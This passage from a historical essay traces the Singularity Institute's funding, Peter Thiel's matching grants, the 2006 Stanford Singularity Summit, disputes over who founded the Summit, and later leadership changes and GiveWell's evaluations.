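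The institute's tax returns do not support 2005 either. According to Timelines, every return up to 2006 gave the institute's purpose as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI. In 2007 the institute changed this to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) and building a community of researchers. It did not add the aim of improving humanity's chances of "surviving future technological advances" until 2010. This is weak evidence by itself, because a small charity can easily copy a sentence from one year's form to the next.

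The institute talked about risk more after the move. In 2005 it gave presentations on AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Stanford and at two gatherings of people interested in life extension and related technologies. Yudkowsky also wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Nick Bostrom co-edited.

By April 2006 the institute was describing itself as "a research and public interest institute" for beneficial AI, the Singularity and global catastrophic risks, and it wanted to bring together gifted researchers to work on them. Its main goal was still to make sure that somebody created beneficial AI, but in 2000 Yudkowsky had said simply that the institute existed to build the superintelligence. The newer description would have been easier to present to a university or a wealthy donor, and by then the institute was working with both.

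### Thiel's money

Peter Thiel, the co-founder and former chief executive of PayPal, ran Clarium Capital, a hedge fund in San Francisco. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to a limit of $100,000. Donors gave enough to receive the full match, so the appeal raised $200,000, which is also the total on Wikipedia. Thiel joined the institute's advisory board on 13 February 2006.

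For the 2004 challenge grant, Emerson had looked for several donors to put up $10,000 between them. For the new appeal, Thiel alone put up $100,000. The other supporters' half was nearly three times the $35,000 reportedly raised in total by the 2004 appeal. The institute could now think about hiring, and in April 2006 Emerson referred to "our new hires".

The money mattered much more to the institute than to Thiel. In 2006 he pledged 35 times as much to the Methuselah Foundation, which supports anti-ageing research, in the form of a $3.5 million matching grant, according to "Technology Is at the Center", *Reason*'s interview with him from the 2007 Summit.

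That April, Emerson wrote in an email to the life-extension blog Fight Aging! that Thiel supported the institute partly because its aims, and above all Yudkowsky's work, had impressed him. Thiel's remarks at the 2009 Summit were consistent with this. The New Atlantis reported him saying that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board.

Emerson did not describe how Thiel and Yudkowsky first met. The move to California probably helped, since it brought the institute close to Thiel's office ten months before the appeal began. But by then the institute also had an executive director seeking donors and several more years of Yudkowsky's writing to show them, and it is impossible to separate these causes by dates alone.

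Thiel continued to give, in larger amounts. On 10 May 2007 the institute announced a $400,000 matching challenge with his backing. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported the news in Emerson's words, as the blog had done for "3 Laws Unsafe". The appeal included a ten-minute video of interviews with supporters, including Aubrey de Grey and Christine Peterson. Others may have helped Thiel fund the match, because the announcement quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* thanks "our matching fund donors". At about the same time, Ray Kurzweil, who had been an adviser, became a voting member of the board of directors.

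According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation were important funders of the institute until 2015. The institute was no longer as poor as it had been in 2004, but it relied heavily on one patron, as it had before the Atkinses ran short of money.

### The Summit at Stanford

The first Singularity Summit took place on Saturday 13 May 2006 in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. A month earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) had sent the press release to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* and told readers to reserve seats quickly because they were apparently going fast. Admission was free, whereas the 2003 conference Emerson had promoted at Stanford had a regular price of $395.

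The two events shared several speakers. Kurzweil was to give the keynote, and Bostrom, Eric Drexler and Steve Jurvetson were also returning. John Smart, whose organisation had held the 2003 event, was also listed. The newer names included the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, the novelist Cory Doctorow and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory. Thiel and Emerson were the moderators.

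The organisers invited sceptics too. Todd Davies, associate director of Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, said in the release that some people viewed the Singularity "as unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable". The author Bill McKibben was to appear from Maine as a life-size 3D image. Hofstadter was to discuss the chance that a network of superminds would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. Yudkowsky was to discuss how people could shape an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, for humanity's benefit. He had argued this on mailing lists for years, and would now present it at Stanford alongside well-known writers on technology.

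Accounts differed on whose event the summit was. In its April post, Fight Aging! called the institute "the principal driving force". Emerson replied that this was only partly accurate. He said it was a Stanford event, organised by the Symbolic Systems Program and co-sponsored by the institute, KurzweilAI.net and the Stanford Transhumanist Association. The press release lists more co-sponsors, including Thiel's Clarium Capital, but also gives the Stanford programme as the host.

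Even so, the blog was probably right about who did much of the work. The institute and the Stanford programme announced the Summit jointly, but Emerson was the first of three press contacts, and his was the number to ring for further information. He also had good reason to emphasise Stanford's part, because the university's name would impress people who had never heard of the institute.

The blog had gone further in praising Emerson. It said that since he "took the reins", the institute had changed from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group, culminating in Thiel becoming its adviser and patron. Emerson replied with his remark about Yudkowsky's work because he worried that readers would think he was solely responsible for Thiel's involvement. The correction is credible because it reduced his own credit, though a fundraiser also benefits when people believe that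 the research attracts the money. It does not contradict the blog's main point, since Yudkowsky's writing could have interested Thiel while Emerson built an organisation that Thiel was willing to fund.

### Who founded the Summit

Later announcements gave different lists of founders. In a September 2008 release, copied in *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, the institute credited Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel. Emerson was the contact for that release and had the title of curator, so he probably wrote or approved the list.

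In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Singularity University's press release (2012) credits the institute in its first paragraph, and Kurzweil and Thiel near the end. It does not mention Emerson, who had left the institute almost four years earlier. Another account in circulation credits Yudkowsky, rather than Emerson, alongside Kurzweil and Thiel.

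Every list of individuals includes Kurzweil and Thiel, who both spoke at the first Summit and backed it through their organisations. The evidence from 2006 best supports Emerson as the practical organiser. That year's release lists Yudkowsky only as a speaker, although he may have helped plan the event. All the lists omit Davies and the Symbolic Systems Program, which organised the event according to Emerson's account at the time.

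The Summit grew, and by 2008 the institute was its host. The 2007 Summit ran for two days in San Francisco and cost $101,577, according to *SIAI*. This was more than the institute's entire income in 2004. The 2008 Summit, in San Jose, had Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, as a keynote speaker, along with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 paper had made the idea of the Singularity widely known.

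One of the Summit's most important results came after Emerson left. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, went to America to look for their first investors. Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel, and Thiel invested. *Book Review*, an essay on the Millicosm blog, takes this story from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit, which is probably when they met Thiel. The conference therefore helped DeepMind build powerful AI with Thiel's money while the institute was still working on the theory meant to make such AI safe.

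### The argument about speed

In the comments under the same Fight Aging! post, a reader called Kip challenged Emerson over the institute's wish to accelerate the Singularity. He began by saying that the institute's members seemed far too confident that it would turn out well. Another commenter replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip then quoted the institute's website, including its statement about starting the Singularity that "someone has to do it".

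Emerson replied that some of the site was years out of date. This was a fair point about the page Kip had quoted, which was probably "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay the institute released in 2002. But Emerson could not blame old pages entirely, because he had reprinted the institute's advice to speed up AI in his May 2004 bulletin and had now been in charge of the institute's publicity for two years. He told Kip that he hoped to update the site after the Summit, but only if that was the best use of the staff's time.

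He also suggested that the institute's aims might be clearer if Kip read "Friendly AI" wherever the site used "Singularity". Kip said he still found nothing in the quoted passages to suggest that the institute would go ahead only if it was safe. He then asked why not work to delay the Singularity, even for a day, if it was likely to be dreadful.

Emerson thanked him for the discussion but did not answer. He had already partly answered by saying that someone would probably work out how to build a self-improving AI eventually. If so, people needed to study how to make one safe, and Emerson complained that there were too few of them and too little money to hire more. That is a good argument for safety research, but not for speeding up the rest of the field. Kip accepted that someone would probably succeed, but thought his own contribution would be too small to matter, like a single vote in a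 presidential election.

Thiel seems to have understood the institute much as Kip did. Years later he remembered it as wanting faster progress with a little care, and said that by 2015 its people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He may have simplified things, because the institute's 2004 policy was already cautious. But if its largest donor got this impression, its older message was still reaching people after its views had changed.

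### Goertzel, Vassar and the later judgements

In 2008, years after giving up on Flare, the institute backed another software project, OpenCog, an open-source effort to build a general AI. Its leader was Ben Goertzel, who had spoken at the 2003 conference and became the institute's director of research in 2007. According to Timelines, OpenCog started with a grant from the institute and with code and designs that Goertzel's company, Novamente, had produced since 2001. Google's programme for student programmers funded eleven interns to work on it in the summer of 2008.

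Goertzel's work for the institute was limited to OpenCog, so despite his title he was not directing Yudkowsky's research. The project was hard to reconcile with the 2004 policy, since the institute had not finished a theory of Friendliness but was now paying for general AI code that anyone could use. Perhaps the institute thought such early work carried no major risk. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had given OpenCog less priority. Emerson may have been one of the project's main supporters, but the institute could also have changed its mind for other reasons.

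Emerson left in early 2009, after about five years as executive director. Timelines does not give a reason. On 16 February, Michael Vassar announced that he was the institute's president. Apparently nobody held Emerson's old title until November 2011. The Singularity Institute (2009) listed Vassar as the contact in its press release for the 2009 Summit, held in New York that October, as it had listed Emerson the year before.

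Brandon Reinhart, in *SIAI*, judged that the institute achieved more in 2009 than in 2008 while spending less. It held a larger Summit and started a Visiting Fellows programme, which brought promising people to work with the staff. The comparison makes Emerson's last full year look worse, but Vassar inherited an established conference and a major donor.

By then the institute was attracting a different kind of supporter, people who wanted to know where their money would do the most good. *Singularity Summit* (2010), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that readers kept asking whether the institute deserved donations. The writer knew of it only through talking to Vassar and reading two blogs, Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, which had carried much of Yudkowsky's writing. In 2003 Yudkowsky had wanted to write a book on rationality to attract programmers. His blog posts on the subject were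 now attracting these new supporters, who were likely to ask hard questions about how a charity was run.

When GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff that February, Yudkowsky was earning about $80,000 a year, more than three times his old fellowship, and Vassar was earning $60,000. The institute, which had once struggled to pay one researcher, now had two other full-time employees as well. The Summit was making a small profit. GiveWell did not recommend the institute.

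In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticised both the institute's ideas and the way it worked as an organisation in a long LessWrong post, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation. Timelines credits Muehlhauser with "improving professionalism and reputation with donors", which is close to what Fight Aging! had praised Emerson for in 2006. Karnofsky was writing three years after Emerson had left, so his post is only indirect evidence of how well Emerson had managed the institute. Some of the earlier improvement may have been lost in the years without an executive director, or it may have been smaller than the Fight Aging! blogger thought.
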